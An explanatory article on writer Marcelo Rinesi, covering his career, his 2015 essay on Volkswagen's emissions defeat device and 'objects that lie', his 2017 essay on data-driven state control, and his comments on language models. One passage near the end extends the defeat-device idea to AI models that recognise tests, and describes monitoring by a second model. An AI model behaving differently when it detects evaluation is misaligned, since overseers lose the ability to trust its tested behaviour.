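# Marcelo Rinesi: career, essays and views on AI

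## Who is Marcelo Rinesi, and what posts has he held?

Marcelo Rinesi is an Argentine data analyst, AI consultant and science fiction writer. He has been assistant director and then chief technology officer of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a small American think tank that studies the social effects of new technology. In his most widely reported essay, from October 2015, he argued that companies would program everyday products to deceive regulators and owners. He also writes a blog and two newsletters, one of them devoted to short science fiction.

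There is little public information about Rinesi's career. Much of it comes from short biographies on the sites of organisations he has worked with. Most are undated, and the only clues to their order are details such as an association's old name or whether a colleague has finished his doctorate.

### The IEET and what it stands for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James J. Hughes founded the IEET as a US nonprofit in 2004. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the best-known book on the dangers of advanced AI. Hughes was still executive director at the end of 2023, according to the IEET's *2023 Progress Report & 2024 Plans* (2023).

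Both founders come from the transhumanist movement, which holds that people should be free to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, had already started the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The association and the IEET have similar aims and have worked together, but the association is an activist body while the IEET is closer to a research institute. Some people who accept IEET fellowships do not call themselves transhumanists, so a post there is weak evidence that someone is one. Rinesi also held an office in the association, which is somewhat better evidence.

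The institute calls its position "technoprogressive". In its statement of aims, IEET says that technological progress can make people freer and happier, provided that the technologies are safe and access to them is fair. The 2023 report contrasts this position with those of two opponents, the "bioconservatives", who would forbid human enhancement, and enthusiasts who want no regulation at all. It counts religious conservatives, environmentalists, disability rights activists, left-wing critics of biotechnology and some bioethicists among the bioconservatives. The questions between these two positions are practical, such as how much clinical testing a genetic enhancement needs before parents can choose it for a child, and which enhancements people should buy and which a public health service should provide as a right.

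Some of the institute's commitments go much further than that. IEET favours a definition of personhood that includes all sentient beings, "whether human in origin or not", which would in principle cover a sentient machine. It also expects that within fifty years AI, nanotechnology, genetic engineering and cognitive science will let people overcome the limits of the human body and live healthy lives well beyond a century. Rinesi's own writing is much gloomier.

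The IEET is also small, which affects how much an officer's title there means. Its main income in recent years has been a bequest of about $1.1 million from the trust of the late Klaus Otten, which it can spend only on programmes about AI and human enhancement. By December 2023 it had received roughly $434,000 of the bequest. Small donations over the previous two years came to $800. The institute uses this money to fund postdoctoral fellowships on AI and work at the University of Massachusetts Boston and on human enhancement at the University of Turin. It also publishes position papers and a peer-reviewed journal dating from 1998, and has about fifteen fellows who write articles and books under its name.

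The institute has also taken an interest in science fiction. One of the programmes it launched in 2006 collected images of posthuman and non-human intelligence from fiction and popular culture. Rinesi may have had nothing to do with it, but as a fiction writer he was not out of place on the staff.

### Mathematics and open-source software in Buenos Aires

*Marcelo Rinesi*, an entry in the advisory board listing of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, is probably the earliest surviving account of Rinesi's working life. The entry is undated, but it lists him as joint assistant director of the IEET and the World Transhumanist Association. The IEET did not exist before 2004, and the association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, so the entry most likely dates from between those years. It could be later if the writer kept using the association's old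 name.

Rinesi was then a mathematician, IT consultant and writer in Buenos Aires, and he taught mathematics at the Universidad de Buenos Aires. Lifeboat mentions no degree, but he had edited the first student-run online science magazine at the university's Faculty of Exact Sciences, which suggests that he had studied there. He also belonged to a research group at the university developing theory and software for studying "certain mathematical phenomena related to financial markets". Lifeboat does not specify the phenomena and lists no papers, so it is hard to tell how substantial this research was. He ran tutoring groups, wrote software for exhibitions and judged the Olimpíada Nacional de Computación y Matemática, a yearly national contest for mathematically gifted school programmers.

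Much of his consulting involved open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. He worked on some of the first open-source installations in the northeast of Argentina. At the Universidad Nacional del Nordeste, he helped set up the Faculty of Medicine's first email server running on Linux, an open-source operating system. He also worked in the region on the first intranet application for a law firm in its province. In Buenos Aires he led the development of websites and internal networks for companies, and advised clients including Citibank and Telefónica de Argentina on testing and installing communication systems.

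He also built internal tools for managing customers, tracking software licences and keeping an inventory of installed programs, and coordinated the running of a company data centre. Such work involves finding out what software an organisation has and whether it works. It may have influenced his later essays about products that nobody fully understands, though the similarity could be a coincidence. Lifeboat's entry was written too early to cover those essays.

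Alongside his consulting, Rinesi wrote for magazines and websites about technology, business and life in Argentina. Lifeboat's list of these publications includes *Wired*, *The Straits Times*, *Computer Bits*, *Your Workplace Magazine*, *Student Traveler*, and two sites read largely by Linux users, Linux.com and NewsForge. He also held a post at the Future Technologies Advisory Group (FutureTAG), a consulting and media group that aimed to explain radical scientific advances and assess their effects on people and businesses.

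Lifeboat's entry doesn't mention AI. FutureTAG and the two transhumanist posts already show Rinesi's interest in how new technology affects societies, but the technical work listed is in mathematics and business software.

### Chief technology officer of the IEET

By October 2015 Rinesi had become a data intelligence analyst in Buenos Aires who divided his time between freelance work and the job of chief technology officer at the IEET, according to the technology news site The Verge. The site interviewed him that month for *Welcome to the internet of paranoia*, a feature about the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the Internet of Things (everyday objects that contain software and a network connection). His essay on the scandal, which the security news site Help Net Security carried on 7 October, prompted the interview.

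The Verge also summarized the institute's beliefs, writing that technology benefits society only if it is evenly distributed and does not manipulate or exploit its users. IEET's own statement of its aims mentions distribution too, but it refers to safety instead of manipulation. The difference may reflect the subject of the article. It may also reflect the reporter's conversation with Rinesi, since manipulation by companies is much more his theme than the institute's.

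He moved from assistant director to chief technology officer sometime after Lifeboat's entry and before October 2015, a period that could be as long as a decade. IEET's leadership page lists both posts but gives no years for either and doesn't explain what the chief technology officer does. The role was presumably part-time, since the institute is small and he was freelancing at the same time.

Rinesi was still linked to the institute two years later, when the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow (2017) quoted a phrase of his in *Demon-Haunted World*, a column for the September issue of the science fiction magazine *Locus*. Doctorow introduced him as being from the institute but gave no job title.

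The leadership page still lists Rinesi, but part of it is out of date, so he may no longer hold the post. The page describes his colleague Steven Umbrello as managing director and a doctoral student at the University of Turin. Umbrello became managing director in April 2016, when his predecessor, Hank Pellissier, resigned (IEET, 2016). By December 2023 the institute was calling him Dr. Umbrello in its annual report. His entry was therefore written between those dates and has not been corrected since, and Rinesi's may be just as old. The 2023 report doesn't mention Rinesi, but that proves little, because it is a fundraising document without a full list of staff.

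IEET's leadership page and The Verge's article both call Rinesi a "data intelligence analyst", which presumably covers similar work to "data scientist". Neither source uses the title "data scientist" or calls him a fellow of the institute, and nor does Lifeboat's entry.

More recently he has described himself as working in AI. The author line on his newsletters reads "AI Architect. Worries a lot." By November 2025 he was calling himself a cognitive architecture designer and consultant. In AI research a cognitive architecture is usually a plan for how the parts of a system, such as its memory and reasoning, fit together, so the two titles probably describe much the same job.

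We can mostly only guess how he moved from business software to AI. According to his biographies, he was a mathematician who became a data analyst and then an AI consultant, a common enough route in those years, but they don't explain why he took it or when he began writing about AI. The Verge described his 2015 essay as a restatement of his concerns, which implies that he had been worried about technology companies for some time before he could use Volkswagen as an example.

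### Newsletters, blog and books

The institute published the 2015 essay on its website. Most of his other writing appears in places he runs, including a personal blog. He also posts on the social network Bluesky.

The blog's posts also go out by email in a newsletter described as "whatever my blog is about this week". The newsletter directory Reletter lists 110 issues on the publishing platform Substack, all free. In August 2025 or very soon after, Rinesi moved the newsletter to a rival platform, Beehiiv, telling subscribers he had done so "for reasons you either suspect or wouldn't care much about".

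This newsletter regularly lists topics that have been gaining ground on arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before journals publish them. In the issue of 5 September 2025, Rinesi (2025) picked out three: 3I/ATLAS, the third object from outside the solar system that astronomers have caught passing through it; extensive air showers, the cascades of particles that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere; and the secrecy rate, a measure from communications theory of how much information a sender can transmit without an eavesdropper learning it. He notes that he filters heavily to keep out most of the papers on generative AI. That is slightly surprising for someone who works in the field, and it makes the newsletter a poor guide to how much he thinks about AI.

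He publishes his fiction in a second newsletter, *Adversarial Metanoia*. The title seems to combine "adversarial", which in machine learning describes an input built to fool a model, with "metanoia", the Greek word for a change of mind. Rinesi promises short science fiction "on an stochastic schedule", meaning at random intervals, but the newsletter has come out fairly regularly. Reletter classes it as a weekly and counts 260 issues, though the listing is undated and the total may well be higher by now.

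He has at least three books, all of them fiction:

- *The Ontociders*, a short science fiction novella. IEET's leadership page lists it without a date.
- *The Fatou Entries*, a collection of science fiction stories, also undated there. The name is presumably a nod to Pierre Fatou, a French mathematician who studied what happens when a function is applied to its own output over and over.
- *Viral Fixpoint*, which collects most of the newsletter's stories from 2019 and 2020 and so cannot have been finished before 2020. Rinesi gives it away as a PDF without copy protection, under a Creative Commons licence, which lets readers share it.

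The leadership page does not include *Viral Fixpoint*. The institute may have overlooked it or chosen to leave out a free PDF. It may also have written Rinesi's entry before the book existed, in which case the entry's description of him as chief technology officer dates from 2020 or earlier.

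## Why did Rinesi expect products to cheat their regulators?

Rinesi's essay came out less than three weeks after American regulators accused Volkswagen of rigging its diesel cars to pass pollution tests. He saw the cars as an early example of a kind of cheating that would become common as manufacturers put software into everything. He argued that companies could use programmable products to deceive inspectors in a way they couldn't with ordinary objects, and he thought they would find the profits too tempting to refuse.

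### The Volkswagen fraud

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device. The term usually means software or hardware that makes a product behave differently when someone is testing it, but the legal definition also covers devices that never recognise a test. *How They Did It* (2017), a study of the cars' software by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that the EPA counts anything that weakens a car's emission controls in conditions a driver would normally meet, with exceptions for starting the engine, for emergency vehicles and for preventing accidents.

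Regulators mostly test cars on rollers, which let the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car follows a fixed schedule of speeds. One American schedule lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. The schedules are public so that independent laboratories can repeat a test and compare results fairly, but every manufacturer therefore also knows exactly how a car will be driven during a test.

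Volkswagen's engine software treated every trip as a possible test at first. It compared the distance covered with the time since the engine started, and checked the result against stored upper and lower limits for each known test. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every test, the software switched to its road settings and turned down some of the pollution controls. Colyer points out in *How they did it*, a plain-language summary of the study, that the method could be imperfect as long as it erred towards assuming a test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

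Volkswagen had commercial reasons to cheat, because emission controls use fuel and wear out parts. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the company's soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the rules required 120,000.

Volkswagen admitted that 11 million vehicles worldwide carried the software, Scientific American reported. In January 2017 it pleaded guilty to defrauding the US government and obstructing an investigation. The criminal fine was $2.8 billion and the civil penalties were another $1.5 billion, according to *Volkswagen's Emissions Evasion*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas. A separate settlement with American regulators cost $15.3 billion.

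### Objects that lie

The IEET published Rinesi's essay under a title predicting that the Internet of Things would bring "a vague dread of a malicious world". The P2P Foundation later republished the whole text under the heading *A world of unethical objects is upon us*.

Rinesi starts from the idea that nearly all regulation assumes that people lie and objects don't. A driver might lie to an inspector about always wearing a seat belt, but a lamp, even a faulty one, doesn't adjust its electricity use to fool an inspector who measures it.

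Software ends this because a program can contain a strategy in the game theory sense, a rule for acting differently depending on what the other side does. The rule can be as simple as "if this looks like an inspection, behave; otherwise, don't". The product needs no intelligence to follow it, since its maker has done the scheming in advance. Rinesi wrote that Volkswagen's cheating "borders on applied demonology" because inspectors now had to deal with matter that seemed to be working against them.

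Rinesi thought better tests would not solve this problem. A technical standard has to be precise to be fair, since companies must be able to know what it requires. But the more precisely regulators define a test, the easier it is for software to recognise. If they invent a new test, the manufacturer can send out an update that cheats that one too. He also thought that even if companies published all their code, checking it for unwanted behaviour would be unfeasible, because companies often can't make their own programs behave as intended.

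He expected the cheating to spread beyond pollution. A silent update could turn a television or bathroom scale that complied with privacy law into a surveillance device. One company's devices might make a competitor's devices work badly, except when regulators were watching. He asks whether a self-driving car is slowing down to give way to more expensive models, and whether an air conditioner is really less efficient with another company's thermostat or is "just not trying as hard". These examples are speculative, and Volkswagen's is the only real case in the essay.

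The "vague dread" of the title comes from being unable to answer such questions. Rinesi compares it to owning a computer full of programs the owner doesn't remember installing, which do unknown things for unfamiliar companies. He expected people to come to feel the same way about cars, street lights and buildings.

### When cheating pays

The essay's economic argument is an analogy with financial fraud. The gains are large and the punishment comes late, so organisations keep giving in to temptation, whatever happened to the last one caught. Rinesi conceded that Volkswagen's punishment looked steep but still expected other companies to cheat too.

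He gives no figures, but an invented example shows how both things can be true. Suppose cheating earns a company 100 on every unit it sells, and the fine is 1,000 per unit if regulators find out. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is 50, so cheating is profitable. Raising the chance to 15% makes the expected fine 150, which is more than the company gains. Even a fine of ten times the gain fails to deter a calculating company when the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Delay weakens the deterrent further, since the executives who took the profit may have left by the time the fine arrives.

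Doctorow makes much the same calculation in his 2017 *Locus* column, and adds the technical cost of getting around safeguards. He proposes raising the penalty to the maximum by dissolving companies that cheat. In the example, a regulator that could not raise its chance of detection above 5% would need a fine of more than 2,000 per unit.

Governments may not be willing to go that far. *Internet of Things That Lie*, a post on Boing Boing, the technology and culture blog that Doctorow co-owned, argued that a fine reflecting the real harm would put the company out of business, and so hurt employees, customers and shareholders who had done nothing wrong. In practice, the punishment is usually closer to a tax on the proceeds. If that is right, deterrence depends mostly on making detection more likely.

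This reasoning holds only if someone at the company calculates whether cheating is worth it. Volkswagen's American chief executive, Michael Horn, blamed "a couple of software engineers", and the software may have begun as a stopgap to meet a deadline. A fine on the company is less likely to deter a few employees who are mainly worried about a launch date.

### Who gets to look inside

Boing Boing called the essay excellent but objected that Rinesi had left out the laws against reverse engineering (taking a product apart to find out how it works). In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act can make it a crime to bypass a digital lock on software, and Europe has similar rules. A manufacturer that puts even a simple lock on a thermostat or an insulin pump can therefore threaten legal action against anyone who examines its code. This stops independent researchers, consumer groups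 and competitors who might otherwise help regulators catch cheating.

The objection is a good one, and it strengthens Rinesi's case. Kennedy (2019) notes in *De-camouflaging Chameleons* (*European Journal of Law and Technology*) that the Volkswagen affair was ironic because the EPA itself had opposed changes to copyright law that would have made it easier to investigate the software in cars.

The security expert Bruce Schneier had published a similar warning, *Volkswagen and Cheating Software*, on 30 September, a week before Rinesi's essay reached Help Net Security. He imagined light bulbs that fool energy inspectors, sensors that misreport the temperature at which food has been stored, and voting machines that work perfectly except on election day. He wanted companies to open their code to everyone, because private laboratories rather than governments had exposed Volkswagen. He and Rinesi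 disagree on this less than it first seems, because Schneier accepted that publishing code achieves little unless people keep analysing it, but he thought enough outsiders could do so. He also warned, as Rinesi did not, that a company could disguise its cheat as a programming mistake, and that intent would be hard to prove because products ship with thousands of real mistakes.

Schneier seems to have influenced the legal literature more than Rinesi has. Kennedy quotes Schneier at length and does not cite Rinesi, although the article's main idea, "chameleon devices" that hide what they are doing, is very close to Rinesi's. Doctorow credits Rinesi by name, but says he called modern computer science "applied demonology", when Rinesi was describing cheating like Volkswagen's.

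The essay got most of its attention from the technology press. When Nick Statt interviewed him for The Verge, Rinesi compared modern life to the delusions of James Tilly Matthews, an early-nineteenth-century Welshman who believed French agents were using a machine called the "air loom" to read and control his mind. "It's basically Google and Wi-Fi," Rinesi said. He agreed that connected objects could make people safer and smarter, but expected them to become a platform for advertising, tracking and overcharging. He also thought their complexity had become unmanageable. "Nobody knows the full stack any more," he said, meaning all the layers of hardware and software in a product. Colby Moore of the security company Synack told Statt that some companies don't know all the ways their own products work.

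Ian Bogost, a game designer and professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was worried too, but less fatalistic. He told Statt that the industry's behaviour was too haphazard to be a conspiracy, and that governments already had the means to control it. He said they had used these powers in the past but let them lapse with the industry's encouragement. He took Europe's actions against Google as a sign that governments might be reclaiming them.

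European car regulation fits Bogost's account rather well. The EU banned defeat devices in 2007, but Germany, Spain, Slovakia and the Czech Republic later admitted that they had not inspected vehicles for them since, according to LabGov, a research group on urban governance. Volkswagen did not need to outwit those regulators. Rinesi's argument assumes that inspectors try hard and are fooled anyway, which may be true of some future cases, but in much of Europe the first problem was that regulators neglected to check.

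A day after the interview, The Verge's co-founder Thomas Ricker commented on it in *The Internet of Things will be as corrupt as the companies that control it*. Ricker (2015) found Rinesi's view "downright dire" compared with his own complaint that most smart devices were dumb and overpriced, but he added two recent cases of suspected cheating. James Dyson had just accused Bosch and Siemens of selling vacuum cleaners that cheated on the EU energy label, which both companies denied, and Samsung was defending itself against laboratory results suggesting that its televisions did the same.

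Ricker also wrote, probably wrongly, that Volkswagen was the first company caught using software to defeat environmental tests. Colyer mentions that General Motors was caught in the 1990s with cars that treated a switched-off air conditioner as a sign of a test. According to Kennedy, Ford reached a settlement over similar devices in 1996, and regulators fined seven truck manufacturers in 1998. This history supports Rinesi's claim that companies reoffend whatever happened to their predecessors, but it weakens his suggestion that objects had been honest until recently.

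### How the cheating came to light

Investigators uncovered Volkswagen's fraud without reading its code. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit working with California's air regulator, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out why cars polluted more in use than in tests. They measured emissions from BMW and Volkswagen cars under more realistic conditions than those of the official tests. Only the BMWs matched their published figures. The team published its findings in 2014, and Volkswagen later admitted the fraud under further pressure from the EPA.

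Road testing avoids Rinesi's dilemma about precise tests because a car on an ordinary road isn't following a published schedule that its software could recognize. Road measurements are harder to repeat exactly, which is a drawback if a company disputes the result, but they don't have to replace the laboratory test. A large gap between the road and laboratory results is reason enough to investigate. The council has since published a method for finding defeat devices by systematic vehicle testing, which TRB's *Catching Defeat Devices* summarizes. Kirill Levchenko, who co-wrote the 2017 study, told UC San Diego that testing on rollers "is just not enough anymore".

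Volkswagen began selling the cars in 2008, about seven years before the EPA accused it of cheating, and it improved the cheat along the way. Contag and colleagues found engine software dated 3 December 2014 with an extra check on the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. California's regulator was already investigating. The dates don't prove that Volkswagen was reacting to the investigation, but the extra check closely resembles the update "with new lies" that Rinesi described ten months later.

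The study is also the best test of his claim that inspecting code is unfeasible. The researchers had no source code. They worked from firmware, the finished program stored in the engine's computer, together with technical documents that had leaked to car enthusiasts who tune their own engines. They wrote a tool called CurveDiff that searches firmware automatically:

1. It converts the program into a form in which it can trace where each value comes from.
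2. It finds every place where the program looks up a point on a stored curve.
3. It picks out pairs of look-ups that use the same input, such as the time since the engine started, but different curves, and checks whether the program uses the two results as upper and lower limits on another value, such as distance.
4. It compares those limits with the published schedules of known emissions tests.

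A match is hard to explain innocently, because there is little legitimate reason for an engine to store a copy of an official test. The team analysed 926 pieces of firmware and found potential defeat devices in 406, spanning eight years. Colyer adds that 333 of these had at least one test profile switched on. The researchers confirmed that the detection logic in 247 pieces of firmware changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas, one of the main ways of reducing nitrogen oxides. They estimate that the method is at least a hundred times faster than testing on rollers. They analysed whatever firmware they could obtain, so the numbers don't show what share of diesel cars cheated.

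So Rinesi was too pessimistic about one kind of inspection. Once investigators know what a cheat looks like, they can search for it in hundreds of programs. But CurveDiff can't find every kind of cheat, and it would miss the one that the same researchers found by hand in the Fiat 500X. The car has a catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides and needs regular cleaning, which uses fuel. One set of rules for starting the cleaning applied only during the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds of driving, about the length of a standard test. The software relied on a simple timer and didn't compare the trip with a test schedule. The technical documents labelled the two sets of rules "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving". These findings don't refute Rinesi's broader claim that nobody can check all software for every sort of bad behaviour.

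The study also complicates his picture of a company programming its own products to lie. The researchers found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch wrote both defeat devices, and that Volkswagen and Fiat then switched them on and adjusted them.

### Other cases

Rinesi was right that the problem went beyond one carmaker. Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay $800 million to settle the American case against it, without admitting liability. After the scandal, Britain, Germany and France tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan. On average they emitted more than six times the limit. Many of these manufacturers, however, had not hidden what their cars were doing, but claimed that the law exempted it. Rinesi expected companies to lie, but a generous reading of an exemption achieved the same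 result more easily. Felix Domke, who co-wrote the study, has since examined the software of dozens of engine control units. In the abstract of a talk listed by C3VOC, a volunteer group that films hacker conferences, he writes that courts more often than not found the suspicious logic to be a defeat device.

Outside the car industry, the closest match to the essay is a case that Doctorow describes. In 2015 HP sent millions of printer owners what looked like a routine security update. Six months later the printers stopped working with ink cartridges that HP had not approved. This combines two of Rinesi's predictions, the harmful silent update and the product that works badly with a competitor's parts, although the target was the customer rather than a regulator. Doctorow also reports that the graphics card manufacturers MSI and Asus had repeatedly sent reviewers cards set to run faster than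 was safe. Like Volkswagen, they aimed to fool professional testers, but their cards did not need to detect a test.

Some of the pressure on customers was open. Keurig built a coffee machine that scanned for the company's own cups and rejected others. Buyers noticed at once, sales fell, and Keurig backed down. Visible restrictions like this are annoying, but customers can punish them, unlike hidden cheating.

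The dread predicted in the essay's title has less support. Kennedy argues that most consumers don't understand what connected devices can do without their knowledge, and soon forget about it. That suggests inattention more than dread. Rinesi told The Verge that the system depends on people choosing to ignore the risks of mostly free technology. Perhaps people can dread the risks and still ignore them, since many computer users distrust their machines and click "accept" anyway, but then the dread has little effect.

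Rinesi's essay does not mention AI models, but a related difficulty arises if a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Volkswagen's software detected the test and then changed how the engine ran, whereas a model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour. An inspector would also have no equivalent of Volkswagen's stored curves to find, since developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The nearest thing to a road test is to monitor AI systems while people are using them, often by having a second model review the first one's actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, argues in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that such oversight matters because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. Its testing indicates that several of the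 properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

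## What does Rinesi say about AI, in argument and in fiction?

Rinesi mostly writes about AI as something companies and governments use on other people. He shows much less interest in machines that might pursue their own goals. In 2015 he worried about manufacturers whose software deceived inspectors. In 2017 he wrote about governments that might use software to manage their citizens, and by late 2025 he was posting about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

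### A government that works like Facebook

Rinesi (2017) argued in *Any sufficiently advanced totalitarianism is indistinguishable from Facebook* that a government with enough data could control people through a constant stream of small rewards and punishments. The IEET published the essay in October 2017. Its title plays on Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic.

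Rinesi starts by observing that people are more likely to cheat on their taxes than to walk barefoot into a bank, even on a hot day when their feet hurt. The punishment for tax fraud is far worse than a few stares, but the stares are certain and immediate, while the tax office may take years to notice the fraud, if it ever does. He argues that people respond to how certain and how quick a consequence is, as well as to how bad it is. He calls the concern with speed illogical but consistent.

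Some invented numbers show how this could let a state control people with small penalties. A fine of 1,000 with a 2% chance of being imposed costs an offender 20 on average. A certain loss of 30 is a stronger deterrent, though it is less than a thirtieth of the fine, and it will probably feel larger still if it is immediate. In his Volkswagen essay, Rinesi argued that companies would go on cheating because punishment was late and uncertain. Here he imagines a state that has removed both problems, at least when it deals with individuals.

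He uses Facebook as his model because it already does this with rewards. He writes that another minute on the site guarantees a small, immediate dose of emotion set off by other people, though it won't make anyone happy. The company's business is to know its users well enough, and have enough material, to keep delivering that dose alongside advertisements.

Governments had much blunter tools. Rinesi thinks most laws that people generally obey reflect what society had already agreed on. Without that agreement, the state can enforce a law only occasionally and late, so the law seldom works. One of his examples is from Argentina, where many people see nothing wrong with buying dollars, regardless of the law. The other is misogyny, which he thinks people accept almost everywhere.

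Rinesi predicts that a digitised state could respond the moment someone did something it disliked. It could fine them, lower their credit score, tell their employer or notify their child's school. It could also tailor the punishment to each person, since it would know what they cared about. Rinesi names no country, but readers in 2017 were most likely to think of China's plans for "social credit", which the press often described as a single score for every citizen. His prediction differs from that scheme because he explicitly rules out generic "points" or "achievements".

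The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, attempted something similar with human informers and paper files. Rinesi says this surveillance scaled very badly and was economically and socially ruinous. Software would be much cheaper, but only if the government let it decide who gets which reward or punishment without an official considering each case. Everyone from the local policeman to a grandparent's pharmacist would then contribute to a part of the state devoted entirely to one citizen. He expected such a system to shape people's decisions "before we even make them".

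The psychology at the start of the essay is sound enough, but the engineering is much more doubtful. Rinesi assumes that the state can detect bad behaviour with near-total certainty. Software that judged 50 of a person's actions every day and got 98% of them right would still make an average of one mistake a day about that person. If real offences are rare, most punishments will be mistakes and will teach people very little about how the state wants them to behave. They might frighten people, which a totalitarian government could find useful, but that is closer to the old kind of control than to Facebook's.

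This assumption is also hard to reconcile with his 2015 essay, in which he doubted that companies could control their own programs. In 2017 he expects governments to build a far more complicated system that works, and he doesn't consider that citizens might learn to game it as Volkswagen gamed the emissions tests. A person who knows which actions the state records can perform the approved ones and do the rest elsewhere.

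His evidence comes from social networks and mobile games, which mostly keep people doing something they already half want to do. Getting people to give up something they want, such as dollars when the peso is losing value, is probably harder. On the other hand, leaving a state is harder than closing a Facebook account.

The essay doesn't use the term AI, but it describes computing power that is constantly "thinking about you". Language models have since made part of the scheme more practical, because they can read ordinary messages and write a different reply to each person, though mistaken judgements remain a problem.

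### Language models, work and science

In late November 2025 Rinesi made several claims about current AI in posts on Bluesky. Because the posts are short, most of the reasoning below is a reconstruction of what would have to be true for him to be right.

One was a comment on research into an AI writing tool on a job site. Rinesi argued that language models make plausible text effortless to produce, so channels that anybody can write to lose their value as signals. A signal here is something readers can use to learn about the sender because it takes effort to produce.

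Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are good. A letter tailored to the job takes an hour to write, so only the keen applicants send one. They include 15 of the good applicants and 10 of the other 80. If the employer reads only the tailored letters, 60% of them come from good applicants, compared with 20% of all applications. Then the site adds a free writing tool and all 100 applicants send a tailored letter. The letters may be better written than before, but only 20% of them now come from good applicants.

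Employers can still use evidence that the tool can't produce, such as a paid trial, a reference or a friend's recommendation. Trials are expensive, and references and friends favour people with connections, so a good applicant whom nobody knows may lose the most. But the old letters were also unfair because they rewarded fluent writers, and a writing tool could help a good programmer whose English is poor. Whether the loss matters depends on the job and on how well the letters used to predict performance in it.

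He also argued that the workers generative AI hurts most are those who cannot negotiate. His claim starts from who has the power to keep the gains, rather than from the tasks a machine can do, as many forecasts about AI and jobs do. If a translator on a freelance site can work twice as fast with AI, a client can halve the rate, as long as enough other translators will accept it. Hollywood's screenwriters were in a stronger position because they had a union. After a long strike in 2023, they won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI.

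This works best when AI is a tool and the employer still needs the worker. A studio that can do without writers has little to fear from a strike, so bargaining power might only delay the damage for the workers who have it. A fair test of Rinesi's claim would compare workers who do similar tasks, some with a union or scarce skills and some without, and see whose pay falls further. Comparing translators with surgeons would prove little because their work is so different.

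Rinesi was sceptical of using language models by themselves for mathematics. He wanted developers to pair them with proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, and he was optimistic about mathematicians working with specialised systems. The pairing makes sense because a language model can write an argument that looks right but contains a subtle mistake, and one false step can ruin a proof of a hundred pages. A checker rejects the false step however convincing it sounds. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, since a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

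A year later, AI settled a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Lance Fortnow (2026), who studies computational complexity, called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP*. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, either formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms when written out in full. A shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand steps. The theorem means that, over ordinary numbers,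 the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

Aaronson reports that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a widely used proof checker, so the result fits Rinesi's advice very well. It fits his scepticism much less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI are known for general-purpose language models, and he had put his hopes in specialised systems working alongside mathematicians. He could reply that he doubted language models without a checker, and that these proofs had one. That reply works if the checker corrected the AI's attempts along the way, because the proofs then came from the sort of combination he wanted. If the checker only confirmed a finished argument, the language model did the mathematics and Rinesi underestimated it.

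His harshest comment was that government-led "AI-driven science acceleration" does harm. He was probably thinking of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directed the US Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI models and automating research. The date fits, but the phrase could also refer to similar programmes elsewhere.

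The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are evidence that AI can accelerate some research, which is the premise of such programmes. They are weaker evidence that a government needs to lead the effort, since private companies produced them. They also come from mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, whereas a new drug or battery needs laboratory work. A model that proposes ten times as many candidates won't help much if nobody has the money or staff to test them. The strongest case for Rinesi's view is therefore about budgets. A programme that pays for computing by cutting laboratories could slow science down even if its models are good. One that adds to existing funds and opens up data that researchers couldn't use before is hard to call harmful. Rinesi's claim is too broad unless he specifies which kind he meant.

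### Company minds and competitive gods

Rinesi does not seem to have written about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or about AI taking over from humanity. His invitation to subscribe to Adversarial Metanoia hints at why. It suggests that the future no longer feels like a choice between apocalypse and utopia, and that a creeping fear of "reactionary meanness" has replaced both. The machines behind this meanness have inexplicable thoughts but work for somebody. He calls them "undead machines making money for those unable to invest what they already have". The invitation advertises horror-tinged fiction and he may be exaggerating for effect, but it is close to his essays, where the owners of the technology are always the ones to worry about.

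The openings of four stories listed by Reletter have a similar mood. In "The Nine Trillion Parameters of God", a company uses the latest content-generation models to produce religious material that will spread online and establish "a more competitive god". Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside an AI model. The title recalls another piece by Clarke, "The Nine Billion Names of God", in which Tibetan monks hire a computer to finish a sacred task. Clarke's monks believe in their work, while Rinesi's company is pursuing a business opportunity.

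"Genius" begins with a woman called Jane who wakes each morning in a fog and picks a form of genius from a menu in front of her eyes. In her world, genius, which people think of as part of themselves, has become a product. "The Apple" begins with a green-eyed man handing a journalist an apple that looks "too natural" to have come from a tree, and "Things Kept" opens with a dictionary-style definition of a vault. Of the three openings, only that of "Genius" plainly involves AI.

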